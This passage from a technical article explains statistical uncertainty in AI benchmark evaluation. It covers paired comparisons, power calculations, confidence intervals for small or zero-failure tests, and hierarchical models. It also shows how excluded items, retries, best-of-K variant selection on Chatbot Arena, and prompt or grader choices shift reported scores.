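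| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many trials | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one trial per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many trials | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Evaluators commonly estimate prediction noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the final scores. Another method is to calculate the variance on each item and then average. Wang compared the two in a simulation of five runs of 100 coin-flip items. The estimate from whole runs had about 500 times the variance of the per-item estimate, because five final scores are very little data.

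To estimate data noise, the evaluator has to subtract the leftover prediction noise from the variance of the item averages. In the 200-item example of the previous section, the item averages had a variance of 0.162, and subtracting 0.06/5 gives a between-item variance of 0.15. When Wang skipped this step in a paired comparison on the math benchmark MATH500 with five trials per item, the estimated data variance was off by around 70%, and even using 2,000 items did not reduce the error.

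### How many items a comparison needs

A power calculation gives the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size. *Power* is the chance that the test finds the gap if it exists. For a gap of δ, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, Miller gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the models' success probabilities, W_A and W_B are the within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per item. All of these values can come from earlier results.

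Miller sets ω² to 1/9, assumes no randomness in the answers, and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items. The paper therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 is an arithmetic slip. Miller derives it from scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but these give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 items. The assumption of no randomness is a bigger problem for the advice. With one sampled answer per item and a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model, the requirement rises above 3,600.

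If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap the test can detect with 80% power. In Miller's example with 198 items, running 10 trials per item instead of 1 lowers this gap from about 13 points to about 7.5.

The formula also shows why the 3-point gap between models A and B in the previous section was inconclusive. In that comparison, ω² was 0.06, each model's within-item variance was 0.06, and each model had 5 trials per item. With 200 items, the test has 80% power only for gaps of 5.7 points or more. Detecting a 3-point gap with the same power would have taken about 730 items.

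The gaps in the HumanEval table are the smallest observed gaps that would be statistically significant. A power calculation would give larger ones, because the test will miss a true gap of that size half the time.

### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well such intervals work with few values. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. It did worse on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals were no better.

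The shortfall averages 2.5 points over all success rates, but it is largest near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. If a model fails 1% of the time, a test of 100 independent trials has a 37% chance of showing no failures. The normal interval then runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true failure rate.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The *Wilson interval* has its center at (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) and extends

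z/(1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

either way, with z = 1.96. The Bayesian alternative starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and updates it with the data. After S successes in n trials, the result is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. Standard software computes both in one line.

Suppose a model gets 19 of 20 items right. The normal interval runs from 85% to 105%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%, and the Bayesian one is almost identical. A developer who requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 85% would pass this model with the first method and fail it with the other two.

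For clustered items and for paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian models built for those designs had the right coverage at every test size. The simulations somewhat favored the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true success rates from the same distributions that the Bayesian models assumed, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. In the paper's other simulations, where that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals for single scores became too wide on small tests, but the Bayesian methods generally still covered the truth at least as often as the normal ones. With thousands of independent items, all of these methods agree.

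Safety evaluators often need to interpret a count of zero. Suppose a model produces no unsafe answers in 100 trials. The standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the normal interval has zero width. A better approach is to ask which failure rates could plausibly have produced this result. With a true failure rate of q, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

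The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is about 3%, so the data are compatible with a model that fails 1 time in 40. This bound is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues find the interval too wide for general use, but for a safety claim the guarantee is probably worth the extra width. The two-sided version gives an upper limit of 3.6%, so a report should state which version it uses.

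| Failures | Trials | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 17% |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

When there are no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The first row matches the simulated network attack in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, where a success is the dangerous outcome. The later result of 1 success in 30, about 3%, is well below the 17% bound.

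These bounds require independent trials. If the 100 trials were 10 attempts at each of 10 requests, and the model treats a given request the same way every time, the test has sampled only 10 requests. The upper bound on the failure rate for requests of that kind is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Clustering the standard error would not show this added uncertainty, because with no failures the clustered standard error is also zero.

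### Hierarchical models for nested or scarce data

A suite of agent tests may have several benchmarks with dozens of tasks in each, but only a few trials per task because one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. Estimating each task's success rate separately gives very noisy results, and pooling all the trials hides the differences between tasks and benchmarks. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual rates together.

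*Partial pooling* moves the estimate for each task toward the suite's average, and moves it further when the task has fewer trials. Suppose a model's success rates on the tasks in a suite average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between tasks. If the model succeeds in 9 out of 10 trials on one task, the estimate for that task is roughly 69%, because 10 trials are weak evidence and a 90% success rate would be unusual for this suite. If it succeeded in 180 out of 200 trials, the estimate would be roughly 87%.

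The UK AI Security Institute offers software for such models, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. In the paper's first demonstration, which has far more data, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model's 95% intervals for its success rates were 44% to 49% on coding and 83% to 85% on reasoning. The paper compares these intervals with conventional error bars of one standard error, and calls the conventional bars overconfident because they are much narrower. The ordinary 95% intervals are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so with this much data the hierarchical model added almost no precision for the two subjects.

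The hierarchical model did change the overall score. It gives around 65%, midway between the two subjects, whereas averaging over all the items gives 78% because there were five times as many reasoning items. A plain average of the two subject scores would also give around 65%, so the difference comes from choosing a different quantity to estimate, not from better statistics.

In the other main demonstration, which is closer to the intended use, Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A standard binomial model fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary more from task to task, predicted new data better by a standard statistical criterion. This is good evidence for the beta-binomial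 model on agent tasks, but it doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage with fewer than 20 data points, because nobody knows the true success rates on GAIA. The clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues are more direct evidence on coverage, though the reservation about matching assumptions still applies.

The mixed models that gave NIST narrower intervals belong to the same family, since they pool information across models and items.

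Unlike a plain average, though, these methods require the evaluator to choose the distribution of the outcomes, the levels of grouping, and the shape of the distribution from which the groups are drawn. A Bayesian version also needs *priors*, which are assumptions about plausible values before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative. But in the coding and reasoning example, one prior puts a 95% probability on the standard deviation between subjects being less than 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 percentage points near the middle of the scale. The two subjects were 37 points apart. Thousands of items overrode that prior, but with 20 items per subject it would have pulled the two scores much closer together. A report that uses such a model should state the priors and show how the results change under wider ones.

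The fitting can also fail. HiBayES estimates the model by random sampling in four separate chains, and the evaluator should report whether the chains agreed. The usual check is a statistic called R̂, which should be close to 1.00.

Finally, the report should state the rule used to decide whether two models differ. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. This rule can mislead when data are scarce. A model with 7 successes in 10 trials has a Bayesian interval of roughly 39% to 89%, which contains the interval of a model with 600 successes in 1,000. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, although the first model might be 20 points better or 15 points worse. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference itself, as Bowyer and colleagues do.

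### One gap, several verdicts

Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, that score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. The correlation between their item scores is 0.37. Four competent analysts could test the 2.7-point gap in four ways:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, ignoring clusters | 1.20 | 0.4 to 5.0 | Yes |
| Paired, ignoring clusters | 0.95 | 0.8 to 4.6 | Yes |
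| Unpaired, clustered | 2.19 | −1.6 to 7.0 | No |
| Paired, clustered | 1.74 | −0.7 to 6.1 | No |

The last row is the right one for a claim about new math problems, because the ten translations of a problem are not independent. If a report gives only "Dreadnought is significantly better (p < 0.05)", readers can't tell that the analyst ignored the clusters.

Pairing and averaging can instead make a difference easier to detect. Wang compared SWE-bench Verified scores from two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between the runs. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each item's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. The averaged result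 is sound, but it applies to a stretch of training rather than to one finished model.

With enough trials, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false items correctly and another has a 61% chance. With one trial per item, the standard error of the gap is 7 points, too large to tell the models apart. More trials would shrink the standard error until the gap was clearly real, though still only one point. Wang points out that both models would score 100% if each instead submitted its most common answer to each item from many trials.

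## Accounting for which data and runs were kept

The formulas for sampling error start from a list of graded results. By then, someone may have removed items, repeated failed runs or set aside answers that a script couldn't read. This biases the score if the removed results would have scored differently from the rest, and makes the interval too narrow if they were the most erratic ones. Collecting more data under the same rules doesn't fix either problem.

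| What gets selected | Effect on the score | Effect on the interval | Counts to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset of items | Biased if the missing items are easier or harder than the rest | Omits the uncertainty about the missing items | Items in the full benchmark, items used |
| "Broken" items | Usually too high if reviewers checked only items that models failed | Too narrow if the removed items gave erratic results | Items reviewed and removed, with reasons |
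| Crashed or timed-out runs | Too high if dropped runs were heading for failure | Omits the uncertainty about unfinished runs | Runs started, crashed and timed out |
| Refusals | Either direction, depending on the target quantity | Omits the uncertainty about refused items | Refusals for each model |
| Unparseable answers | Usually too high if dropped, too low if counted as wrong | Omits the uncertainty about what the answers were | Unparseable answers and how they scored |
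| Retries | Too high if only bad outcomes trigger them | Too narrow, because unlucky runs disappear | Retries, their triggers and the results they changed |
| Model variants | Too high if only the best one appears | Centered too high | Variants tested, with all their scores |

### Fifty unanswered items

Suppose a model attempts 500 items, gives no usable answer to 50 of them, and gets 360 of the other 450 right. Dropping the 50 gives 360/450, or 80%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Counting them as wrong gives 360/500, or 72%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 8-point gap is about four times either standard error, and the 95% intervals (76.3% to 83.7% and 68.1% to 75.9%) don't overlap. Dropping the items also gives the smaller standard error, despite leaving less data, because the standard error depends on p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and this shrinks as p moves away from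 one half.

Let u be the share of items without an answer, a the accuracy on the answered items, and m the accuracy the model would have had on the rest. Accuracy over all the items is then

(1 − u)a + um,

and dropping the unanswered items overstates it by u(a − m). Dropping them amounts to assuming that m = a, and counting them as wrong amounts to assuming that m = 0. If m were 50%, the right figure here would be 77%, which neither method gives. With no information about m, the score could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. Adding the sampling error at each end widens the range to 68% to 85%.

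The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model answers 495 of the 500 items and gets 381 right. If the evaluator drops unanswered items, the first model wins by 80% to 77%. If the evaluator counts them as wrong, the second wins by 76% to 72%.

How to treat missing answers depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A customer who wants to know how often the model will deliver a correct answer should count a missing answer as a failure. A researcher who wants to know whether the model could solve the item should rerun it with a longer time limit or a better parser, which gives some evidence about m.

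How to count refusals depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous capabilities, counting a refusal as a failure understates what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusal. In a test of whether a model declines harmful requests, a refusal is usually the desired answer, and dropping it lowers the score. Messing dropped three refusals from 144 responses in a demonstration on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 94% of the responses were safe, and dropping the refusals could change that figure by only about 2 points. Readers can check this only because the paper gives the number dropped.

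### Subsets and broken items

Reported scores on SWE-bench Verified cover different sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it later fixed the problems with the other 11 and used all 500. If a model solves 358 of 477 tasks, its score is 75.1%. On the full set, its score would be between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. A 2-point lead over a model tested on all 500 would therefore be inconclusive even without sampling error.

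Some benchmark items should be removed or repaired. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.958).

Evaluators can introduce bias by checking only the items that models fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59% of these tasks had flawed tests. That is a good reason to stop using the benchmark, as OpenAI did, but the figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the company's later audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, also drew on records of failed attempts.

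Suppose an evaluator uses such an audit to correct a score. A model passes 400 of 500 items, and 10% of its passes and 10% of its failures are on broken items. If the evaluator reviews only the 100 failures and removes the 10 broken items among them, the score rises from 80% to 81.6%. If the evaluator reviews all 500 items and removes all 50 broken ones, the score stays at 80%. Reviewers can avoid this bias by examining every item, or a random sample, without seeing the models' results. OpenAI came close to this when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems for unclear instructions and unfair tests.

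Removing items that every model solves changes scores too. If two models solve 60 and 57 of 100 tasks, removing 10 that both solve lowers their scores to 55.6% and 52.2%, and the gap grows from 3.0 to 3.3 points.

### Failed runs and retries

Dropping crashed runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 2.1% with three times the specified resources, but the score did not change significantly because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. If 60% of all runs succeed and 5.8% crash, dropping the crashed runs would raise the score from 60% to 63.7%.

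Some crashes do hide successes, though, since the model solved tasks with still more memory that it could not solve under tighter limits. Evaluators should state the limits and count the runs that hit them. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench set a limit of 8 hours for every task, which frontier models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 often exceeded that maximum, and the maintainers note that they had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies. A reader could reasonably blame either the model or the setup for those failures.

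Retries can have the same effect as dropping runs. Suppose each attempt at an item has a 72% chance of a correct answer, an 18% chance of a wrong one and a 10% chance of an unreadable one. Retrying until the answer is readable gives a score of 72/90, or 80%, the same as dropping the unreadable answers. Allowing one retry after any failure, including a wrong answer, gives 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.72, or about 92%. This is a legitimate two-attempt score, but reporting it as a single-attempt score is misleading.

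### The inflation from best-of-K selection

*Best-of-K selection* means trying K variants or configurations and publishing only the highest score. Suppose that all the variants have the same true score μ, and that variant k gets a measured score of μ + σZₖ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and each Zₖ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest score is μ + σ × max(Z₁, …, Z_K), so on average it exceeds μ by

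inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ.

To calculate the expected maximum, let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. The chance that all K draws fall below z is Φ(z)^K. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and therefore

E[max] = ∫ z · K · Φ(z)^(K−1) · φ(z) dz,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For K = 2, this is 1/√π, or 0.56. For larger K, software can compute it numerically. The table assumes that σ is 2 points and that the team prints an ordinary 95% interval around its best score.

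| Variants tried (K) | E[max] | Inflation (points) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 8% |

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that tries 10 equally good variants and reports the best score gains about 3 points from luck alone. That much variation is realistic for software agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at temperature zero. A team's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run it kept.

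The formula assumes independent, bell-shaped noise of equal size. If all the variants attempt the same items, σ should include only the noise that differs between variants, as in a paired comparison. The formula also assumes the team reports the same measurement it used to pick the winner. The team can avoid the inflation by retesting the winner and publishing only the new score, or by choosing the variant on a separate set of items.

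The assumption of equal true scores matters most. Suppose the true scores vary with standard deviation τ. The best measured score then exceeds the average true score by E[max] × √(σ² + τ²), but part of that excess is real, because the winner tends to be a better variant. The inflation relative to the winner's own true score is

E[max] × σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

With σ and τ both at 2 points and K = 10, the winner scores 4.4 points above the average variant. Half of that is a real improvement and half is luck.

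### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented the conditions for best-of-K selection on Chatbot Arena. The site scores models on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of votes against the other model and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. The researchers collected random matches from January to March 2025 and found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under anonymous names, without having to publish all the results. Google tested 10 variants. Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, then made one model public, which ranked second.

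Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard to show that luck could change a ranking. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the models they submitted and competes on the leaderboard.

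LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the identical copies' scores had overlapping intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because best-of-K selection inflates scores through that same noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11, so publishing the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average.

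The operators had a better case against the paper's simulation. One passage put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for 10 variants, and another put it at about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the operators, objects that the result depends entirely on a variance the researchers chose. The note also says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck. The formula with τ supports that distinction. In the operators' simulation of identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

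Messing's estimates help explain the disagreement. He used 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches to calculate the expected gain from choosing the best of 27 variants under three ways of scoring the matches, then projected the results to the number of votes a model typically has at launch.

| Who scores the matches | Gain with 163 votes per model (Elo points) | Gain with 3,464 votes per model (Elo points) |
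|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

Private testing offers a large advantage when there are few votes. With thousands of votes, the estimate for human voting and the operators' figure of 11 points from 50 tests both imply a σ of about 5 points. The operators therefore seem to be right about the size of the effect on a mature human leaderboard, although even 10 points can change the order of models with close scores.

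More votes help much less when a single judge model does the scoring, because they don't remove that model's biases. Messing arrives at 41 points by assuming that the developer can also choose a favorable judge and prompt, as a company can when it runs an open benchmark itself. If the leaderboard sets the same judge and prompt for everyone, the judge's general leniency cancels out in comparisons between models.

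The operators also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote after release. It disappears at once if the published score uses only the new votes. If the score pools old and new votes, the bias fades gradually, so an 11-point gain from 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 more. Singh and colleagues warned that the rules did not prevent a company from releasing a different model from the one it tested, and new votes can't help in that case.

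The site, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules, but the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. A score that relies on pre-release votes is now labeled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. If a model joins the leaderboard before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Readers still don't know K, the number of variants tested, because the policy does not require anyone to publish it.

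### How few votes decide first place

Leaderboard operators also delete votes, for instance when they suspect spam, and a few deletions can change which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

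Arena scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)), where θ is a model's strength. Because testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, Huang and colleagues gave each vote a weight of 1 and calculated how quickly the gap in strength between two models would change as that weight fell. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the full Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changed. Refitting confirms the swaps they report, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the order.

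| Dataset (human votes) | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions.

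An ordinary standard error reflects chance variation in the data, not the effect of removing the most influential votes or test items. Suppose two models attempt 10,000 items. Model A alone gets 550 right, model B alone gets 450 right, and they tie on the rest. A leads by 1 point with a paired standard error of 0.3 points, which is highly significant. Removing 101 of the items that only A got right, about 1% of the test, puts B ahead. Removing 101 items at random would hardly change the lead. With a million items and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.03 points, but removing about 1% of the items, chosen the same way, would still reverse the result.

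Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) proved this more generally in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. Sensitivity to dropped data depends on the size of an effect relative to the noise in individual observations, and that noise doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating such results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them.

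The two-vote result reflects the fact that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23% of trials. Such deletions typically move an estimate by a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the two models must have been smaller than that, and an interval for the gap would have shown the tie. Webdev Arena is a better example of fragility that intervals don't reveal. One model was the sole leader there even after the researchers allowed for overlapping intervals, but removing 160 votes (1.5%) ended its sole lead.

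For two models on the same benchmark, the smallest number of exclusions that would reverse their ranking is easy to find. If A solves 12 more items than B, removing 13 that only A solved will put B ahead. When an evaluator has excluded more items than that, readers need to know why.

### A record of exclusions

Reports of clinical trials usually include a participant-flow diagram that shows how many people the researchers considered, how many entered each group, how many dropped out and why, and how many the final analysis included. An AI evaluation can account for its items and runs in the same way. Terminal-Bench's notes for version 4.0 contain part of such a record. The maintainers removed two tasks because every current model solved them, two because of refusals, two because solutions had become public, and two for quality or compatibility problems. They also fixed 19 tasks. The first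 part of the version number now changes when updating old scores requires a rerun, and the second part changes when it requires only regrading.

A fuller record for the two models in the missing-answer example might look like this, with invented details:

| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark | 520 | 520 |
| Removed before any run: wrong answer key | 12 | 12 |
| Removed before any run: duplicate | 8 | 8 |
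| **Items attempted** | **500** | **500** |
| No usable answer on the first attempt | 64 | 8 |
| Answered on the single retry (correct) | 14 (11) | 3 (2) |
| Still unanswered: refused | 18 | 2 |
| Still unanswered: timed out | 15 | 1 |
| Still unanswered: crashed | 5 | 0 |
| Still unanswered: unparseable | 12 | 2 |
| **Items graded** | **450** | **495** |
| Correct | 360 | 381 |
| Variants tested on these items | 10 | 1 |

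With these counts, a reader can recalculate the result under other rules. If missing answers count as wrong, B leads by 76.2% to 72.0%. Excusing the crashes raises A only to 72.7%, and disallowing retries lowers B to 75.8% and A to 69.8%. If the evaluator drops all unanswered items, A leads by 3 points, about the gain expected from choosing the best of 10 equally good variants if σ were 2 points. The report should also state whether the team adopted each rule before or after seeing the scores.

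## How far prompts, graders, harnesses and providers move a score

Scores can differ even when evaluators keep every result. Researchers have measured these differences by changing the prompt, provider, harness or grading rule while keeping the model fixed. Some effects exceed 80 points, but most of those come from bugs or from small models that don't follow formatting instructions. Among settings a careful evaluator might choose, changing the harness or safety judge has moved strong models' scores by more than 10 points, while changing the prompt wording has usually moved them by less.

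### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran 10 models on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to security-specialized models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested grading changes by regrading stored answers, but had to generate new answers to test changes to the prompt or settings.

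In the table below, a bug is a setting that nobody would keep after seeing its effect, and a choice is one that Berriche and colleagues list as open to reasonable disagreement.

| Change | Largest effect (points) | Model | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a placeholder that confused some models from the answer template | 90.9 (estimated from other models' scores) | Foundation-Sec, 8B | Bug |
| Let the model write past its first line break | 85.9 | Qwen3.6, 35B | Bug |
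| Raise the limit on answer length from 5 tokens to 16 | 81.1 | GPT-5.4 | Bug |
| Use the documented temperature, not the script's default | 40.0 | Primus-Merged, 8B | Bug |
| Match only the start of the answer to the key, not all of it | 79.7 | Primus-Merged, 8B | Choice |
| Score the model's probabilities for the options, not its written answer | 40.9 | Gemma-4, 31B | Choice |
| Give credit for naming a related hacking group | 30.0 | Qwen3.6, 35B | Choice |

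The 79.7-point difference is a doubtful case. RedSage-Bench reports scores under both an exact and a looser match and doesn't name either as official, so an evaluator could publish either. But Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under the exact match and 80.0% under the looser one, and hardly anyone who read its answers would use 0.3% as a measure of its knowledge. Across the eight models that the choice affected, the median difference was 1.3 points.

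Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks through one standardized pipeline. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4, which never moved more than one place. Sonnet 4.6 moved five places on two benchmarks and not at all on the other six. On a 100-question computer security exam, the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of −0.47, meaning that models ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other.

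These shifts don't show that reasonable choices alone would reorder the models, because the standardized pipeline fixed the bugs and settled the choices at the same time. The standardized scores on the 100-question exam were also close together, ranging from 74% to 90%, with neighboring models about 2 points apart.

### Prompt format

The best-known results on prompt formatting come from old models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews an experiment in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's score by up to 76 points and GPT-3.5's by up to 56, with a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5.

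*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using typos, line breaks, personas and other changes that leave the right answer the same. The table gives the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
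|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The first column mostly measures robustness to careless users, since few evaluators would put typos in a prompt on purpose. Paraphrasing is closer to an analysis choice, and only GPT-5 among these four models lost more than about a point from it. Some of each drop is also luck, because the researchers ran each variant once and then picked the worst, the reverse of best-of-K selection. Letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average drop under three of the harshest changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

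Romanou and colleagues found that a single prompt change altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between nearly tied models. The researchers did not rank the commercial models.

Prompts and temperature may affect scores less when a model reasons more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a test of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, at high reasoning effort and with several prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant, and rerunning a single setup gave a similar spread. In 2024, Epoch AI measured 55% on this benchmark for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the model's developer reported 65%. Epoch AI suspected that different settings explained the gap. It now finds that developers' scores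 on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs.

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from graders' trouble reading the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 prompt templates each. On the science exam ARC-Challenge, the small model Gemma-2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the grader compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 responses from four models, accuracy also differed between formats largely because some formats produced answers that the grader could not parse.

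Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than people thought. That holds for the average score, because gains and losses on individual questions mostly canceled out. When people graded a sample of the responses, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA-Diamond only 52% did.

### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), but the same prompt can get different answers on a shared server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects the order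 of the additions, so the model's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

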